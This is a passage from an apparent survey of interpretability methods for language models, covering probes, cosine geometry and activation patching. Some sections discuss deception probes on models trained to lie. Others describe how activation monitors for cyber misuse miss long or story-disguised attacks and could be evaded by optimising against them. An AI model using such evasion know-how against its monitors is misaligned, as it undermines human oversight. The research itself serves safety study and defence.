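which shrinks the first coordinate tenfold, and replace W with W A⁻¹, which makes the weights on that coordinate ten times larger. The two vectors become (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), and their cosine is 0. But every logit stays the same, because

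(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h

For a token whose row in W is (2, 3), the first prompt's logit is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3 before the change and 20 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3 after it. Someone who looked only at cosines would think one model represents the prompts as nearly the same and the other as unrelated.

Any invertible matrix could replace A. As Park and colleagues point out, the training objective depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so the loss is the same for every choice.

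The example concerns vectors after the last normalisation step. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rescaling like A therefore only requires different gains and a matching output matrix. (A model that uses one matrix for both its input and output embeddings would first have to separate them.)

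There is much less freedom to transform vectors before normalisation. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have the same length, so RMSNorm divides both by the same number. After multiplication by A, the second is about seven times as long as the first, so RMSNorm divides them by different numbers. No fixed change to later weights could undo that for every input.

Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve lengths. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to rotate a model's whole residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the output. LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so one must rewrite the model to use RMSNorm before rotating it.

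There is further freedom inside the attention heads and MLPs. The table combines results from Yao and colleagues, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

| Vectors | Changes that leave the output the same | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Final vectors, after normalisation | Any invertible matrix | No |
| A head's queries and keys | Any invertible matrix for the queries, with a matching inverse for the keys | No |
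| Queries and keys that encode word order by rotation | A separate rotation and rescaling of each pair of coordinates | No |
| A head's values | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Neuron activations in a gated MLP | A separate rescaling of each neuron | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections of the whole stream | Yes |

This affects the attention head described by Luger and colleagues that avoids a country's own cities. The dot products between its queries and keys determine where it attends, so their signs are facts about the computation. The cosines between them also depend on the lengths of the queries and keys, which could differ in a model that behaves identically.

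It can also affect engineering. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could discard different words in two versions of a model that compute the same function. They do not dispute that it works in practice, but suggest a distance that avoids the problem:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the model's queries q

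Two keys can be compared by how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one replaced the other. This measure stays the same when the coordinates change because it depends on the keys only through their dot products with the queries.

Comparing a probe with a steering vector requires similar care. Suppose a probe's weights and a steering vector are both (1, 1). Under A, the steering vector becomes (0.1, 1), but the probe's weights must become (10, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 1 to about 0.2, although both work exactly as before.

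Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, so its angles are real facts about the model people use. But they say that researchers must show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. The angles may well recur, since the training process can favor some solutions over others that the objective scores equally. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular.

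Some linear structure is also more reliable than angles, because parallel lines stay parallel under any invertible matrix. "Queen" minus "king" would still match "woman" minus "man". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this sort, so does every model with the same output probabilities.

### An inner product that respects meaning

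Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with another inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Language and gender can vary independently: "king" becomes "queen" if only the gender changes, "roi" if only the language changes, and "reine" if both do. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not independent, because a word cannot make both at once.

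They call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of independent concepts perpendicular. Finding one directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts. They instead assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is statistically independent of its value on the other. If a causal inner product exists, this leads them to use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

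where C is now the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. The formula gives less weight to directions along which tokens vary a lot.

Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix B also changes C, to B C Bᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(Bu)ᵀ (B C Bᵀ)⁻¹ (Bv) = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

So these angles do not depend on the arbitrary choice in the rescaling example. The principle still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they know of no principled way to choose them.

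"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether models represent concepts as directions, using 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For all but one, the differences between matching word pairs lined up much better than differences between random pairs. Most concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were often related, such as pairs of languages. Used as a steering vector after "Long live the", the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not make "King" more likely relative to "king".

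The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of this model, are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represents categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues in response that the perpendicular directions and polytopes appear almost everywhere, "even at places they should not". The steering result is harder to dismiss, because a random direction would not be expected to favour "queen". However, it applies to the final vectors, and Park and colleagues leave open how to extend the inner product to earlier layers.

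### A few coordinates can dominate

Cosine similarity can be misleading even in the residual stream, where every allowed rotation leaves it unchanged. Around 2021, researchers studying models such as BERT and GPT-2 drew attention to "rogue" dimensions, a few coordinates whose values are far larger or vary more than the rest.

Suppose each vector has one coordinate of 100 or −100 and 1,000 others that are randomly 1 or −1. The cosine between two vectors is then about 0.91 if they agree on the large coordinate and about −0.91 if they don't. The effective dimension is about 1.2, although all 1,001 coordinates vary independently. The cosine would be the same whether a later layer used only the large coordinate or only the small ones.

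A common remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives all coordinates equal influence, which is also an arbitrary choice. The result still depends on the axes, which can be rotated. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that such outliers no longer stand out, which makes it easier to store the numbers in four bits each. The large component remains, but is spread over many coordinates.

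### Geometry that changes with context and task

A direction can also change its meaning as a text goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Along the first direction they found, true and false answers switched sides when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of wrong answers. They then added opposite-day prompts to the data used to find the direction, so that it would separate true from false answers with or without the opposite-day instruction.

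This sturdier direction still reversed for some questions during longer conversations. When the researchers replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the direction still sorted general science questions correctly but sorted questions about consciousness the wrong way round. The model's accuracy, by the researchers' answer key, also fell from 86 to 36 percent on the consciousness questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on the general ones.

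In a scripted debate between two models, the direction flipped as Gemma took each side. It changed much less after a clearly fictional story. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. They tried only a few conversations and did not show that the direction causes the answers. Still, anyone who used it as a lie detector would have got the consciousness questions wrong. In a separate test, the same kind of steering had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

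Even a measurement that tracks performance on one task may not do so on another. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the residual stream vectors x₁, x₂, … at successive words as points on a path through Gemma 2. They measured how sharply it bends:

curvature at k = angle between (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) and (xₖ₊₂ − xₖ₊₁)

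A straighter path might make the next vector easier to predict. For natural text, the path was straighter in the middle layers than in the first, and shuffling the words weakened this effect.

They then placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks across it. With longer walks, the model assigned higher logits to words on neighbouring squares, and its path became straighter. Across five walk lengths, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the neighbours' logits. But there are only five points, and both quantities rise with walk length, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

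The pattern did not hold when the model had to learn a task from examples, such as naming the capital of a country. With more examples, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer. On riddles, the path over the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different methods for different tasks. For the tasks with examples, they looked mainly at correct answers, so the experiment does not test whether straightness could distinguish correct answers from errors. They also made no causal interventions.

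### A post-mortem on two methods

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports two failed attempts to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog.

In the first attempt, the researchers collected attention maps from every layer and head and looked for connections between words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". This method works only if each position's vector still represents its original word, but by the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a word's current vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially. The maps also still looked linguistically meaningful after the researchers shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions.

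The second result is a good reason not to trust maps that look plausible, though the paper gives no figures for either result. The drop in cosine is harder to interpret. If a layer adds (0, 3) to the vector (1, 0), the cosine with the original falls to 0.32, but the first coordinate is still 1. The drop shows that the vector now contains much more than the original word, but it doesn't show that the word has gone.

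The second attempt used property inference, which tries to predict human descriptions of a word from its embedding. If a method can predict that a raven is black and has feathers, the usual reasoning goes, then the embedding must contain those facts. The post-mortem takes this half from Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, who used the input embeddings of BERT, a language model from 2018, and three collections of descriptions:

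- McRae lists 2,526 features for 541 nouns.
- Buchanan lists 3,981 features for 4,436 words.
- Binder has ratings of about 530 words on 62 scales, such as how strongly people associate a word with brightness.

The main method was partial least squares regression, which compresses each embedding into a few numbers and predicts the word's features from them. A small neural network did about as well. For the McRae and Buchanan datasets, the score is F1, which combines the share of the top ten predictions that are correct with the share of the word's features that they cover. For the Binder dataset, the score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

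The researchers then replaced the real features with ones that no embedding should contain, and also predicted each set of features from itself to find the highest score the method could reach:

| What the method had to predict | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features, from embeddings | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features, from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
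| Shuffled features, from embeddings | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled features, from themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Differences in word length, from embeddings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers, from embeddings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ceilings for McRae and Buchanan are very low because the data are sparse. In McRae, 67 percent of the features belong to only one word, so the method cannot learn them from other words. A score of 0.25 therefore reflects the dataset as much as the embeddings, and comparing scores across datasets does not show which kind of knowledge the embeddings capture better.

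The word-length test is the most damaging. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each word's rating on a scale with the difference in length between the word and the scale's name, so "sun" gets a 3 on the "bright" scale. The method predicted these meaningless ratings almost as well as the real ones. They suspect this happened because so many ratings were tied. Words of the same length also have identical ratings on every scale, so the method has only a few patterns to learn.

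Another control gave each McRae noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A noun has about 13 features on average, and most of them were still correct. The score is therefore barely sensitive to even absurd category errors, but this doesn't show that the embeddings lack information about categories.

Shuffled features scored well below the originals, at 0.10 compared with 0.25, although the post-mortem describes the scores as nearly the same. The embeddings also did better with real features on a similarity test, which checks how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the real feature data are also its neighbours in the predictions. For Binder, the result was 0.56 with real features, 0.30 with word lengths and 0.19 with shuffled features.

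Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that embeddings place similar things near each other, but the method cannot show which properties make them similar. A raven's vector might be close to a crow's without any part of it standing for "black". Their conclusion is convincing for the embeddings they tested, which come from before BERT's first layer. Later layers, which combine words with their context, could contain properties that the input embeddings lack.

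### Where geometry helps

Geometry is still useful as a first step because it takes little computation. Cosines and principal components need only one run of the model per input, while activation patching needs further runs for each component tested and a sparse autoencoder needs training.

Geometry also suggests hypotheses that researchers might not otherwise think of. In Chinchilla, for example, the keys formed a tetrahedron, which suggested a code for list positions, but that code worked only partly with other labels. Some geometric patterns have since held up in intervention experiments.

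Geometry may also reveal errors before anyone sees them in a model's output. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, note that researchers found gender stereotypes along a direction in word embeddings and used that direction to reduce the bias. They imagine doing the same for a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the Spanish masculine "el doctor". If the model's directions for professions and gender overlap, researchers could write sentences about female doctors to test whether the model mistranslates them, even if nobody had thought of this bias.

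This is a proposal rather than an experiment, and Lee, Liu and colleagues say it works only if researchers commit to a specific quantity in advance. Angles, effective dimension and distances between groups of vectors can predict different failures, and several geometric changes can fit the same failure after the fact. Researchers could, for instance, predict that the model will misgender women most often in the professions whose vectors lie closest to the masculine direction, and then test this by having it translate sentences about women in all the professions.

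## Information that can be read out and information the model uses

Cosines and principal components describe a model's vectors without reference to any particular property. To test whether the vectors contain information about a specific property, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Probes are often very accurate, but a probe is separate from the model, and its training does not depend on what the model does with the activations afterwards.

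### Training a linear probe

To build a probe for past tense, researchers run the model on a few thousand labelled sentences and save one vector x for each, for example the residual stream at the last word in a middle layer. The probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and p is its estimate of the probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts only w and b, to minimise

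loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for the rest. The model's own weights stay the same. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that they kept out of training.

If past-tense sentences have vectors near (2, 5) and other sentences have vectors near (−2, 5), a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates them perfectly. The probe would be just as accurate if every later layer used only the second coordinate.

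People who cite a probe's accuracy often have this picture in mind:

past tense → activation → output

But a probe for past tense can also succeed in these cases:

| What happens | Causal diagram |
|---|---|
| The probe learns the task itself | the word "ran" → activation → a list memorised by the probe → "past" |
| The property is correlated with the real driver | past tense ← a story about the past → date words → activation → output, with the probe reading the date words |
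| The information is present but ignored | past tense → activation → probe, with no arrow from this part of the activation to the output |

### Probes that memorise

Early researchers worried about what a probe could learn by itself, and some checked this by comparing their probe with a probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a different check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. If a vector identifies the word "ran", a flexible probe can memorise that "ran" is a verb, even when the vector contains nothing about grammar.

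Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help here, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The difference between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
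| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 0.1-point advantage on real tags is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second layer (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first).

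Researchers still use such controls, adapted to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

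Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is reasonable if the control covers the right shortcut, but high selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

### Labels that always agree

Correlations often come from how researchers collect their examples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a question given to Qwen3-14B called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (applying rules, generalising, or finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right every time. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark did equally well. The researchers then removed the part of the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of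 answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance.

These questions cannot show whether the probe detected the kind of reasoning or only the format, because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning always coincide. Subtracting one also removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. A steering test provides more independent evidence. Pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another did not work significantly better than pushing them in random directions.

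Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same problem in probes meant to detect deception. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

| Listener | True bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the two columns are identical, so the labels don't determine which one the probe tracks. Jayabahu tried this on versions of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the true bit in conversations with rivals was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations.

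The second result shows that the model still represented the truth, although the first result alone might suggest otherwise. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The ambiguity resolved the other way in versions of Llama and Mistral that gave every rival the same answer, where the probe trained on allies mostly tracked the truth (0.815 and 0.969).

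### Information the model can do without

Researchers can be sure that a network does not need a property if they train it on a task where the property cannot help. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense. Probes could still read tense from these networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, while guessing would give 50 percent. The probes did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

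Much of this information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison, when networks started with random word vectors instead, probes read tense with only 60 to 63 percent accuracy. A probe can therefore pick up information left over from earlier training.

For a model that is already trained, researchers can remove the information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the last layer of BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. For one direction w of length 1, removal means

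h′ = h − (w · h) w

BERT then predicted words from the altered vectors. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions, since removing any dimensions can lower accuracy. BERT's accuracy was 94 percent before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
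| Named entities | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot, even though probe accuracies for the two properties were fairly close. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance dropped when the property was removed.

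The result for grammatical relations is much less informative. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage. A second control gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy then recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too.

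BERT's input in these tests included the words it was predicting, which makes the task easy. When the researchers hid those words, its accuracy was only about 57 percent before any information was removed. Phrase boundaries still mattered little, and part of speech still mattered a lot. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

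Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which models are good at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to recover sentence structure from 32 open models, then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Probe accuracy explained at most about 5 percent of the variation in performance between models, which was not statistically significant. On one narrow test of irregular word forms, the accuracy of a control probe unrelated to grammar correlated strongly with the models' performance.

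### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction sometimes affects the output, and the harder problem is to find which parts of the direction matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

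They then took the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, where feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, and ranked them in two ways:

probe alignment = |w · dᵢ|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit("True") − logit("False")

One ranking orders features by how much their direction lines up with the probe, and the other by how strongly the model's answer responds to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but across all features the two rankings were barely related (a Spearman correlation of 0.10).

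Removing features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of the answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

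An intervention can change a model's answers by breaking the model. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this by measuring coherence, the share of outputs that were still either "True" or "False", which stayed at 100 percent. Coherence would also stay at 100 percent if the model had started guessing, so the direction of the changes also matters. Among 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

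The researchers take this as evidence that the features push the model towards "True". The imbalance is less extreme than it looks, because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, so 12 percent of the "True" answers flipped and 4 percent of the "False" answers did. The model's accuracy also fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the intervention did not make it honest.

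The comparison also favours the shared features, because gradient sensitivity, which helped select them, measures influence on the same answer that the researchers then tried to flip. But sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, as further tests with 16 features each show:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
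| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The researchers chose the most effective set of features without using gradients. They selected features by their contribution to the probe's reading, which is roughly each feature's strength times its alignment with the probe, fᵢ(w · dᵢ). A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment alone would put the feature with the smaller contribution first.

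Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the model uses something that this probe detects. The study is still evidence against interpreting a probe by looking for the features whose directions best match its weights.

It also covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Even within that task, removing the 16 shared features flipped 24 percent of answers about Spanish–English translation and none about classes of animals. The researchers tried the method on a second probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of that probe's signal. Removing features barely changed the original probe's predictions, so the method could not explain them.

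### Readable in every model, steerable in some

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, compared reading and steering across four models. They estimated a direction for each parent concept, such as "part of France", in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For decoding, they checked whether the direction that best matched the vector for "Paris" was the one for France. For steering, they changed that vector h at every layer:

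h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_Germany − v_France)

and checked whether the model now gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France" as the continuation of "Paris is part of". These are the average success rates over the five domains, and the rates for organisms:

| Model | Decoding, average | Steering, average | Decoding, organisms | Steering, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% | 90% | 65% |
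| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% | 80% | 12% |

Decoding worked slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering worked much less often in Qwen. Results also varied by domain. For research topics, decoding succeeded 53 to 69 percent of the time and steering succeeded at most 19 percent of the time.

Neither decoding nor steering succeeded by chance. Shuffling the parent labels reduced decoding accuracy to below 2 percent, and steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions almost never succeeded. Directions learned in one domain often worked for decoding in another, but steering with them was much less successful. Qwen3 14B might still use the hierarchy in a form that these directions do not capture, so failed steering does not prove that a model ignores it.

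*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. A probe restricted to one direction from the image-understanding pathway reached 73 percent accuracy. Removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, and removing larger sets of directions harmed other reasoning at least as much as spatial reasoning. The researchers could read out the information, but they could not isolate a part that the model used only for spatial tasks.

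### When a correlation is good enough

A probe used only to detect a behaviour can work even if the information it reads does not cause that behaviour. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes reuse activations that the model already computes, so they need far less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7 percent.

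The correlation has to hold for the inputs the monitor will see. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens in a prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of long ones. Averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is almost −1. A more elaborate probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3 percent of long attacks, without training on long prompts. But it missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

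Retraining can also break a monitor without anyone noticing. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new truth probe for each, using only conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained once and left unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Where the retrained and fixed probes differed most, both had scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, so testing them on ordinary honest behaviour would not have shown which one to trust.

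Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work if someone optimised against its scores. In that case, it matters whether the probe detects something the behaviour depends on. If it detects only a by-product, an attacker or further training could remove the by-product and leave the harmful behaviour intact.

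## What interventions show and how they mislead

Researchers mostly use activation patching to learn whether a model uses the information a probe can read. Patching copies an internal value from one run into another. It gives causal evidence, but the results are easy to misread, partly because the rest of the network reacts to the change.

### Patching one head

The best-known test case is the sentence about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured

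logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

which averages 3.56 over many sentences of this kind. At that value, the model considers the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Patching a single attention head takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is now "John".
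3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
4. Compute how much of the original logit difference has come back:

recovered = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the original run, −3.5 in the altered run and −1.4 after the patch. Patching the head recovers 2.1 of the 7 units lost, or 30 percent.

A patch that damaged the model until it gave both names the same logit would score even better, at 50 percent. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the two logits separately, although they trust the logit difference more than other measures.

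The altered prompt determines which components patching can find. Both prompts above call for a name, so patching between them misses any component that only detects that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language.

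### Enough to restore, or needed to maintain

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the original one. Patching original values into the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching altered values into the original run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree, as they do if an answer depends on two components, A and B:

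| How the model combines A and B | Restore only A | Disrupt only A |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still right |

A researcher would miss A in the first case by only restoring components, and in the second by only disrupting them.

Restoring one component's output can also be sufficient to recover an answer that depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" even if the head's output is still wrong, because the neuron's saved value already reflects what the head did in the original run.

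### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablating a component requires choosing a value to replace its output. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 11 on the current prompt, 8 on another prompt, and 10 on average. Zero ablation lowers the current output by 11, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resample ablation, which uses the value from the other prompt, lowers it by 3.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If an activation is always 10, for example, later layers may rely on that constant, and replacing it with zero would then cause damage unrelated to the task.

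Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they used mean ablation instead. They averaged each head's output over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name is repeated. Averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, since all of those sentences repeat one.

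### The circuit for Mary and John

The 26 heads in their circuit fall into seven classes:

| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record the first "John" at the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass this signal to the last word, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
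| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other connections alone. They found three name mover heads this way, then tested whether they copy names in general. When they simulated a head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

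Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, when it should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Only four of these had closely resembled name movers before the removal.

### Self-repair

Suppose a head adds 3 units to the logit difference. When researchers remove it, a second head that had added nothing now adds 2. The logit difference falls by only 1, so the first head seems to contribute only a third of what it did. Removing both heads at once would lower the difference by the full 3 units.

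McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. After ablations in the middle layers, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the drop. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

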